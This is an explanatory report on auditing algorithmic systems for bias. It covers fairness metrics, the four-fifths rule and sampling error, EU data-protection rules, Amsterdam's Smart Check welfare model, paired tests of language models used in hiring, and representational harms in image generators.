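Xin and colleagues studied car insurance prices in North Carolina and found that inferred race could make disparities look smaller or larger, because the labelling errors varied with neighbourhoods' racial make-up and wealth. They also cite mortgage studies in which BISG exaggerated the gap. An auditor therefore cannot assume that the true gap is larger than the measured one. One cautious alternative is to report a range. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) combines a company's data with outside public data to work out which group outcomes are compatible with both. If the range is too wide to show whether an impact ratio is above 0.8, the auditor at least knows that the evidence is insufficient.

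### Test cases and clusters

An auditor who creates the test cases doesn't have to infer anyone's demographic traits. If two job applications are identical except for a name that suggests a man or a woman, any difference in score comes from the name. But invented applicants may not resemble real ones, and the auditor may vary the wrong detail. For example, a test that changed only a student's name would have found no discrimination in DUO's profile, which did not use names.

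Even without group data of any kind, software can search for sets of people whom a system treats differently. Holstege and colleagues tried this on DUO's 2014 data and found three clusters, in which the profile had labelled 50%, 19% and 3% of students high-risk. Vocational students and students living near their parents were overrepresented in the first cluster. Using the official statistics, the researchers estimated that 41% of that cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others. Without those statistics, an auditor would have learned little from the clusters that wasn't already clear from the profile's rules. The method cannot establish discrimination by itself, so the researchers present it as a starting point for human experts.

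### What EU privacy law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The restriction makes it harder to discriminate on these grounds, but also harder to detect discrimination. Age and gender are not special categories, as Holstege and colleagues note, so the bank could test its criterion more easily than one about ethnicity.

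The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, broadly the companies that develop them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved this exception to a new Article 4a and widened it from 27 July 2026. Under Article 4a(1), providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally" process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Article 4a(2) extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that use them, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For this second group, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone who relies on the article must meet six conditions:

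- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
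- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

The ban on access by other parties complicates external audits. Article 4a doesn't mention auditors or specify whether a firm working on the company's instructions counts as another party. A cautious company will probably run the auditor's tests itself and hand over only group totals. The auditor then needs to verify that the company ran the tests properly, for example by watching.

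The EU's data protection authorities had asked legislators to keep the strict necessity test and limit the exception's scope, as the National Law Review reported in January 2026. The final text keeps that test for everyone who relies on the exception. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects to the exception as first proposed in the AI Act, because providers would interpret it for themselves, perhaps inconsistently and at the expense of people's privacy. It seems at least as likely that companies will avoid testing for bias because they risk heavy fines for mishandling sensitive data, and Article 4a(2) expressly creates no duty to test.

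### Who chooses and pays the auditor

DUO commissioned the audit that found its own checks biased, so an auditor chosen by the client can still reach a damning conclusion. But journalists had already reported the pattern, and a public agency could hardly have hidden the result. A company whose problems nobody has noticed has more reason to look for a lenient auditor, and auditors want repeat business. A client can also weaken an impartial auditor's work by narrowing the scope or withholding data. Casper and colleagues expect developers to restrict auditors' access unless the law requires them to grant it.

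Reformers point to financial auditing as a precedent. In the US, registered auditors must follow the standards of a public oversight board, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets rules on their independence. AI auditing has no comparable regime, and reformers have proposed several ways to build one.

The UK government considered certifying individual auditors, certifying procedures such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. It found that certifying procedures would be slow and expensive and might suggest a consensus on methods that does not exist, and it judged the market too immature for accrediting firms. It therefore chose to start with individuals, and BCS, the professional body for IT, now leads that work in a national consortium, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. Certifying individuals also depends on training and qualifications that are still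 developing. Qualified auditors may do better work, but they will still depend on their clients for fees.

In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. IEC (2025), the co-publisher, says it is meant to support competence, consistency and reliability. The British accreditation service, UKAS, is developing a scheme to accredit these certifiers, which should help to exclude incompetent ones. But even an excellent certifier can approve a company whose software is unfair, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers only management.

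Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit rules. They argue that fixed standards go out of date too quickly, citing ChatGPT, which changed its underlying model and gained image input and output in less than a year. They also want auditors to examine a company's development process and safety culture as well as its finished product. The main danger is capture, in which the industry comes to control the board that oversees it. Manheim and colleagues cite this problem in drug regulation and believe an independent board would be less vulnerable to it than industry-led standards. But much of the expertise the board would need is inside the companies, and frequent revisions would make it harder to compare one year's audit with the next.

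None of these proposals by itself stops a company from choosing its own auditor. A regulator could assign auditors and charge the company a fee, which would remove most of the auditors' incentive to be lenient. The regulator would need enough money and expertise to choose auditors well, and the power to make companies open their records to an auditor they didn't want.

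## Measuring unequal outcomes in decision systems

An auditor who has the records and knows who belongs to which group can compare the groups with simple arithmetic, but different calculations from the same counts may give different answers about which group fares worse. *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand* (Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders, 2024) sorts the usual measures into those that compare groups' outcomes, those that compare a system's errors about each group, and those that compare calibration, meaning whether a prediction is equally trustworthy for each group.

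### What each measure counts

The table defines five measures. For the last three, suppose that a system flags people for something unwelcome, such as a fraud investigation.

| Measure | Calculation | Whom equality protects | Whom it can neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | People selected ÷ everyone in the group | Groups that the system selects less often | The best-qualified members of those groups |
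| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | Groups that the system selects less often | People who never applied |
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group who should not be flagged | Honest people | Flagged people, if flags are less reliable for their group |
| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged in the group | Flagged people | Honest people in a group that the system flags often |
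| False positive share | People wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | The group as a whole, from an unequal burden of wrongful checks | Honest people in a group with a high base rate |

Selection rates can be equal even when selection is careless. An employer could choose carefully among men and at random among women, selecting the same share of each but rejecting some of the strongest women. In hiring, where people want to be selected, the more serious error is usually rejecting a qualified person, so an auditor would also compare how often qualified people in each group are rejected.

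The measures need different evidence. An auditor can calculate selection rates from a system's logs alone. Someone must also check whether each flag was right before the auditor can calculate the false discovery rate and the false positive share. The false positive rate also requires checking whether the system was right about the people it did not flag, and few organisations collect that information.

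None of the five accounts for people who never applied. Galdon Clavell and her co-authors give the example of an employer who hires 50 of 100 male candidates and 1 of 2 female candidates. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, although something has evidently kept women from applying. They also imagine a company with such a bad reputation among women that only very strong female candidates apply. If it hires men and women at the same rate, it is holding women to a higher standard, and software trained on its decisions will learn to do the same. They propose comparing the applicants and the training data with figures for the whole population, for example from a statistics office.

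### The four-fifths rule

The usual threshold for the impact ratio comes from US employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the EEOC's text (2024 edition), the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying, while a larger gap may not if the numbers are small or a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants.

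*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) argues that software developers often mistake the rule for a legal test. The agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at. US courts have found that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group. Even when the statistics are convincing, the employer can defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related and necessary. The claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the employer as well.

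In December 2026, the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). When the plan became public in July, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) pointed out that liability for disparate impact is written into the Civil Rights Act, which the agency cannot rescind. It added that the EEOC did not expect the change to affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Employers therefore still have reason to calculate impact ratios, which New York City's law on hiring software also requires, but the EEOC, the main official supporter of the 0.8 threshold, no longer backs it.

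The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a company can sometimes pass it by choosing which outcome to count. Suppose fraud software flags 10% of one group and 5% of another. If the auditor counts people who are flagged, the ratio is 0.5. If the auditor counts people who are not flagged, the rates are 90% and 95% and the ratio is 0.95, which passes easily, although people in the first group are twice as likely to face an investigation. When the outcome is unwelcome, as a flag is, an auditor should at least report the ratio of the rates at which the groups receive it.

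Raghavan and Kim also object to developers using the four-fifths rule as a target. A court applies the rule to what an employer has already done, but a developer who trains a model to reach 0.8 can game the figure. They recommend combining selection rates with other measures before launch, when developers and auditors can run tests that would be impossible afterwards.

### How much of a ratio is chance

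Even fair software will select slightly different shares of two groups in any one year. Suppose it selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, an impact ratio of 0.8. To see how far chance could have moved that figure, an auditor can calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For a ratio, the usual approximation works on its logarithm:

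standard error = √[(1 − r₁)/x₁ + (1 − r₂)/x₂]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two selection rates, and x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of people selected. In the example this gives √(0.6/40 + 0.5/50), or 0.158. The auditor multiplies that by 1.96 and raises e to the result, which gives 1.36. Dividing the ratio by 1.36 gives the lower limit of the interval, 0.59, and multiplying it by 1.36 gives the upper limit, 1.09. The data are consistent with anything from a severe disadvantage for women to a slight advantage. With 10,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 0.776 and 0.825.

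Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten of each. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. Raghavan and Kim correctly call the disparity at the larger firm clearly more meaningful, but even there the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 0.41 to 1.09, so chance remains a possible explanation.

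The four-fifths rule does not account for sampling error. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, written when the guidelines were new, found that applying the rule can often lead to large errors, both false alarms and missed disparities. If software gives every applicant the same 20% chance of selection and two groups have 100 applicants each, the lower selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the higher one roughly four times in ten. If the true rates are 50% and 35%, a ratio of 0.7, a sample of the same size will still pass about one time in five.

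Groups defined by several characteristics are smaller, so their ratios are less certain. In the invented bank example, the software selected 24 of 200 women aged 50 or over and 160 of 800 younger men. The ratio is 0.60, with an interval of about 0.40 to 0.90. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that gap, though the true ratio could still be above 0.8. With one eighth as many applicants and the same selection rates (3 of 25 older women and 20 of 100 younger men), the interval would be about 0.19 to 1.86. The approximation used to calculate the interval is rough with so few selections, so an auditor should use an exact method, such as Fisher's exact test.

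Comparing many groups creates another problem, because the impact ratio always compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Suppose an auditor divides 500 applicants into ten groups of 50 and the software gives everyone the same 20% chance of selection. By luck alone, the highest group's rate would typically be near 29% and the lowest near 11%, a ratio of about 0.4, so almost any fair system would fail.

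An audit should still include small groups, since *Gender Shades* found the worst errors in a combined group. An auditor can fix the list of groups in advance, publish the counts and intervals, and say when the evidence is insufficient. The EEOC's text also lets investigators use evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. In very large samples, even a small gap can be statistically significant. With 100,000 people in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49% differ by more than chance would explain, but their ratio is 0.98. An audit therefore needs to report both the size of a gap and its uncertainty.

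### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The measures gave conflicting results when Amsterdam tried to build Smart Check, a fair model for picking out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find a higher share of incorrect applications among them, avoid bias and outperform its own caseworkers. The city went ahead with the project despite objections from welfare clients.

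Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's housing, income, assets and previous benefits. It did not use sex, nationality or ethnicity, though its designers knew that other details could stand in for them. It gave each application a risk score and flagged those that scored above 0.56. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's public register entry for the model, explains that one employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. Even without a rejection, a wrongful flag could do harm, because investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes.

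The city gave Lighthouse Reports the counts for each group. For the original model, those counts yield the following rates for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

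The model appeared to treat non-Dutch applicants worse on three measures. It appeared to treat Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. A city that wanted to defend the model could have quoted only the false discovery rate, and the figure would have been accurate.

#### The city's choice

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that wrongful investigations harm people and that groups should bear that harm evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure concerns the efficiency of the predictions more than their effect on vulnerable groups.

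The choice is defensible, and the measure is practical because the city only needed to verify the flags. But it protects groups better than it protects honest individuals. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group. The table implies that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applications truly merited investigation, so honest people made up 53% and 40% of the groups. An honest Dutch applicant would then have had a 28% chance of being flagged (15 ÷ 53), and an honest non-Dutch applicant a 38% chance (15 ÷ 40). The city would have met its criterion even though honest non-Dutch applicants were about a third more likely to be wrongly flagged.

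#### Reweighting the training data

The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Human experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men, but they seemed slightly less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

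To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the remaining cases it did the reverse. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data. Afterwards the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal.

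The correction that brought this improvement also made other disparities worse. The gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew too. The city had tried to correct only for nationality, so auditors who checked only nationality would have concluded that the correction had succeeded.

#### The pilot

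In mid-2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, now with real consequences. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. It also failed at its main task, since the number of investigations mostly rose while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed from the old process.

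Lighthouse Reports has a better explanation for the poor performance than for the reversal. Caseworkers had labelled more than half of the applications in the training data as worth investigating, but in ordinary work they flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The model therefore greatly overestimated how many applications would need investigating, so a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the errors shifted from one group to another. Some of the shift may be due to chance, because a pilot of a few months produces few wrongful flags in the smaller groups. Applicants in 2023 may also have differed from those in the older files.

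The labels were another weakness, because the city admitted that deciding what was "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgement. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, part of the gap between the base rates of 47% and 60% reflects that suspicion rather than the applicants' conduct. This error would affect every measure in the table except the flag rate.

In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The register now lists the model as out of use, but the entry still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That claim rested on tests done before the pilot. A successful test on old cases justified trying the model under close supervision, and the pilot revealed that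 the correction had not lasted.

Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the newsroom's tests and sent back totals. They could not reproduce the city's original split between training and test data. Their figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in the city's own bias report, but the conclusions were much the same.

### Why the measures conflict

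The disagreement in Amsterdam's figures follows partly from arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its applications that truly merit investigation, and let TPR be the true positive rate, the share of those that the model flags. Correct flags then make up p × TPR of the whole group. Wrongful flags make up (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. If FDR is the false discovery rate, there are FDR/(1 − FDR) wrongful flags for every correct one. Therefore:

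(1 − p) × FPR = p × TPR × FDR/(1 − FDR)

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR

Amsterdam's figures are consistent with this. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of honest people in each group, 53% and 40%, so the base rates are 47% and 60%. Subtracting the false positive share from the flag rate gives the share of people correctly flagged, and dividing that by the base rate gives the true positive rate.

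| Part of the formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| p/(1 − p) | 0.888 | 1.482 |
| FDR/(1 − FDR) | 0.656 | 0.500 |
| TPR | 0.444 | 0.592 |
| Product, equal to the FPR | 25.9% | 43.9% |

If the model had had the same false discovery rate and true positive rate for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants, its false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would still have been about 43%, because their base rate was higher. To lower that rate to the Dutch level without changing the false discovery rate, the model would have had to find only about 27% of the real problems among non-Dutch applicants, instead of 44%.

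#### What the theorems prove

The same equation explains a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the maker, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, a property known as predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides' figures were correct. Among these defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended.

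Chouldechova proved that if two groups have different base rates and a tool satisfies predictive parity at a given threshold, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups, though one of them can. The result applies to imperfect tools, since a tool that never flagged anyone wrongly would have a false positive rate of zero in both groups. Raising the threshold does not help as long as predictive parity holds, and the COMPAS gap persisted at the higher threshold that ProPublica's critics preferred.

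Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for probability scores, which need no threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group with a score of 0.7, for instance, 70% truly have the predicted property.
- Balance for the positive class: people who truly have the property receive the same average score in each group.
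- Balance for the negative class: people who lack the property receive the same average score in each group.

All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof starts from calibration, which makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If y is the average score of people with the property and x that of people without it, then p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both groups only when x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction.

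Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but do not guarantee that a system meets them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are close to perfect or the groups' base rates are close to equal. These results apply to human judges as well as software because they do not depend on the scoring method.

#### What they leave open

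The impossibility theorems rule out equality on every measure at once, but they do not rule out shrinking several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the result when it concludes that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. In Amsterdam, dropping a random quarter of the original model's flags on non-Dutch applicants would have left their false discovery rate at 33.3%. It would have lowered their flag rate from 53.0% to 39.8%, their false positive share from 17.7% to 13.3%, and their false positive rate from 43.9% to 32.9%. Their true positive rate would have matched the Dutch one, and no gap in the table would have grown. This remedy would have been crude and perhaps unlawful, since it treats applicants differently by nationality. Still, a company that attributes a disparity to these theorems should have to show how much of it the base rates explain.

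Which measure should take priority depends on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova considered a simple sentencing policy that gives everyone with a high-risk score a longer sentence. Among people who will not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups equals the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk score adds 12 months and the rates differ by 20 percentage points, people who will not reoffend get sentences that are 2.4 months longer on average in the group with the higher rate. Where a flag brings help, such as a place in a care programme, the people harmed are those the system misses, so an auditor should look first at the true positive rate. For a fraud check, the false positive rate should take priority because it measures the risk that an honest person is flagged.

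### Paired tests for language models

Employers increasingly use language models to read applications. Hiring records may show that a model selects fewer women, but they rarely show whether sex or something else in the résumés caused the difference. A paired test can separate the two, because its applications differ only in a name or another sign of group membership. Social scientists have long sent such pairs to human employers.

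*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied the method to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The study used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. Each model judged one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

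Only the pairs in which the model gives different answers, known as discordant pairs, reveal whether it favours one group. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, had 1,396 of them. It accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The difference, 510 pairs out of 24,024, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be chance:

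χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

Here b and c are the counts of the two kinds of discordant pair. The result for GPT-3.5-turbo is about 186, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Seven of the nine results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which limits false positives by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of tests. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models in that test favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but the study includes only one model from 2023 and did not test the cause.

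A small net gap can also hide many answers that change with the name. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, and many of those answers favoured the White-named candidate. An auditor should therefore report the number of discordant pairs along with the gap. The four-fifths rule is a poor threshold for this kind of test because a gap of 3.01 points passes whenever the favoured group's interview rate is above about 15%, even though every decision behind that gap changed because of a name.

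#### Choosing the signal

A test that uses only a few names is weak, since a model might react to one unusual name rather than to the group. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, and gave men and women of the same racial group the same surname. Names can also suggest education, income or citizenship, so even a careful choice of names does not isolate race completely.

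Real résumés contain other signals too. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They kept work history, education and skills the same, but changed the name and title, the pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and some descriptive words. In one pair, "Mrs. Emily Walker" was an "understanding" professional and "Mr. Ryan Allen" a "technical" one. Five models, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment.

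The male version received the higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In a further experiment on 300 résumés and four models, the researchers gave both versions the same descriptive words. A male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models when the models acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where these details had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in every case.

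An auditor also needs to confirm that a model detects the group each candidate is meant to belong to. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the candidates' groups, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8% of the time. A finding of no bias against Native American applicants would mean little if the model had not recognised them as Native American.

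Most newer models offered women more interviews in one large study, while all five models in the other, a salary experiment, estimated higher pay for men. Both results may be right, because the studies tested different decisions with different signals. An employer that uses a model to shortlist people and to suggest their pay needs to test it on both tasks.

#### Testing under realistic conditions

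Comparing only two groups, such as men and women, can be misleading because it can miss effects that both groups share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a version of each résumé without a name. One Gemini model rated both the male and female versions of an underqualified candidate's résumé below the nameless one, and a Claude model rated both versions of a well-qualified candidate's résumé above the nameless one.

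Telling a model to avoid bias does not always work. Earlier research had suggested that such instructions were enough, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that they failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. Karvonen and Marks had more success by altering the model's internal representations of race and sex, which brought the differences below 2.5% in every setting they tried. An auditor should therefore test with the employer's actual prompt and job description, and repeat the test when the employer changes the prompt or the model.

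Even a realistic paired test covers only the signals that the auditor varies. A hiring model that ignores names may still mark down career breaks, which are more common among women. A test that varies only names would miss this because both candidates in each pair have the same work history. Selection rates from real applications would reveal the disparity, so an audit of a hiring model needs both paired tests and selection rates.

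## Auditing how generative systems portray groups of people

To audit a generative model, an auditor has to collect many outputs, such as pictures of surgeons or bedtime stories, record how they portray each group, and compare them with a baseline. These steps are necessary because a picture or a story, unlike the output of a model that screens résumés, isn't an answer that the auditor can count as a yes or a no.

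### Four harms and their signs

Representational harms include stereotyping, demeaning portrayals and erasure. Rismani and colleagues use a classification that treats unequal quality of service as a separate type of harm, because it concerns how well a system works for people rather than how it portrays them. The table still includes it because an auditor can look for it in the same outputs.

| Harm | What happens | A sign that an auditor can observe |
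|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | The system ties a group to a fixed role or trait | Asked for "a nurse", an image generator draws a woman almost every time |
| Demeaning portrayal | The system presents a group as inferior, ridiculous or threatening | In generated crime stories, the villain has a Muslim name far more often than the detective does |
| Erasure | The system leaves a group out | Several hundred images of "a person" include nobody with dark skin |
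| Unequal quality of service | The system works less well for some users | A chatbot makes more factual errors when users write in a regional dialect |

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* that stereotypes can be neutral or even flattering. A test that checks only for insults will therefore miss many of them.

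### Prompts, samples and labels

The auditor first needs prompts that resemble real use, ideally taken from logs. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) compared about 11.4 million real ChatGPT prompts with a list of 66 common tasks, such as writing a résumé. Only 30% fitted any of the tasks, so even a long list of prompts covers a limited part of what people do with a chatbot.

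An auditor without usage logs has to write their own prompts and should try several wordings. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of how image generators depict hospital staff, found that adding "corporate" to a portrait request tended to produce more men, while "beautiful" produced more women.

Each prompt needs many repetitions because a generative system gives a different output each time. If half of a model's images show women, the share in a sample of 100 will be within about 10 percentage points of half 95% of the time, and the share in a sample of 400 will be within about 5. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran each prompt 400 times per model.

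Small samples can also exaggerate the effect of wording. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 20 images for each of five wordings and found that the standard deviation in the share of men across wordings averaged 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points. With 20 images per wording, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points when the true share is 50%, and less when it is close to 0% or 100%. Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording is therefore probably noise.

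Next, people or software label what each output shows. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a free face-analysis program trained mainly on real photographs, to label each figure as a man or a woman. They used a setting that makes the program return a label even when it finds no clear face. One researcher checked 50 of the images and agreed with 48 of the labels. A check that small cannot rule out an error rate above 10%, and it reveals little about whether the errors fall mostly on one group. An auditor whose labeller often mistook darker-skinned women for men, as the products in *Gender Shades* did, would undercount these women and might wrongly conclude that the image generator underrepresents them.

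Skin colour is hard to measure too. According to Balestri, lighting and background can shift a person's apparent skin tone by more than one step on the ten-point Monk scale, so Balestri corrected the colours of each image before measuring skin tone. Such labels describe only how a figure looks, since a generated person has no gender or ethnicity to check them against.

### A thousand pictures of "a doctor"

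An auditor can draw a finding from the labelled outputs only by comparing them with a reference distribution, the mix of people or portrayals that the criterion treats as right. In an invented example, an auditor in a country with three ethnic groups asks an image generator for "a doctor" 1,000 times. Three people label each image, and the majority labels place 700 doctors in group A, 220 in group B and 80 in group C. The criterion, fixed in advance, is that each group's share of the images must be at least 0.8 times its share of the reference distribution.

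| Group | Images | Current doctors | General population | Equal shares |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 70% | 68% (1.03) | 60% (1.17) | 33.3% (2.10) |
| B | 22% | 25% (0.88) | 25% (0.88) | 33.3% (0.66) |
| C | 8% | 7% (1.14) | 15% (0.53) | 33.3% (0.24) |
| Result | | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The same images pass when compared with the current workforce but fail when compared with the other two references. Chance does not explain the failures, because the 95% confidence interval for group C's share is only 6.3% to 9.7%.

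The auditor should also report where the labellers disagreed. Suppose they all agreed on only 60 of the 80 images of group C, and one labeller saw a doctor from group C in 30 images that the majority assigned to group A. Group C's share is then 6% if only the unanimous labels count, and 11% if a single labeller is enough. Its ratio would be between 0.86 and 1.57 against current doctors, and between 0.40 and 0.73 against the population, so the disagreement doesn't change either verdict. In a closer case it might, and readers couldn't tell if the report gave only the majority count.

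The choice of reference determines what the audit measures. Comparing images with the current workforce shows whether the generator exaggerates an existing inequality, which matters to a hospital that wants to depict its staff as they are. But a generator that accurately copies an unequal profession passes this test, so a school illustrating a careers booklet may prefer to compare images with the general population. If the reference is equal shares, the result depends on how the auditor defines the groups. If the auditor split group A in two, the target for every group would fall from 33.3% to 25%, and group B would pass with the same images.

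The maker of a general-purpose image generator can't know which of these uses its customers have in mind, so *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends evaluating systems under different inputs and design decisions rather than prescribing outcomes such as selection rates within 80% of each other. That is reasonable for the maker, which could publish its results against several references. The school and the hospital know their purpose, so they can choose one reference and defend it.

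Images can match a reference in how often each group appears but still portray the groups differently. For example, all 80 doctors from group C might be standing in shabby clinics. Labellers therefore need to record details such as setting, clothing and role, and the auditor also needs to compare these between groups.

### What tests of image generators have found

In an early study, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) examined Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. According to Gupta and Brown's summary, the generators' pictures of occupations followed old stereotypes rather than the current workforce. Balestri adds that explicitly asking for images that contradicted the stereotype had only a limited effect. In a typical example, earlier audits found that image generators drew physicians and surgeons as White men much more often than the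 real workforce would suggest, according to *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025).

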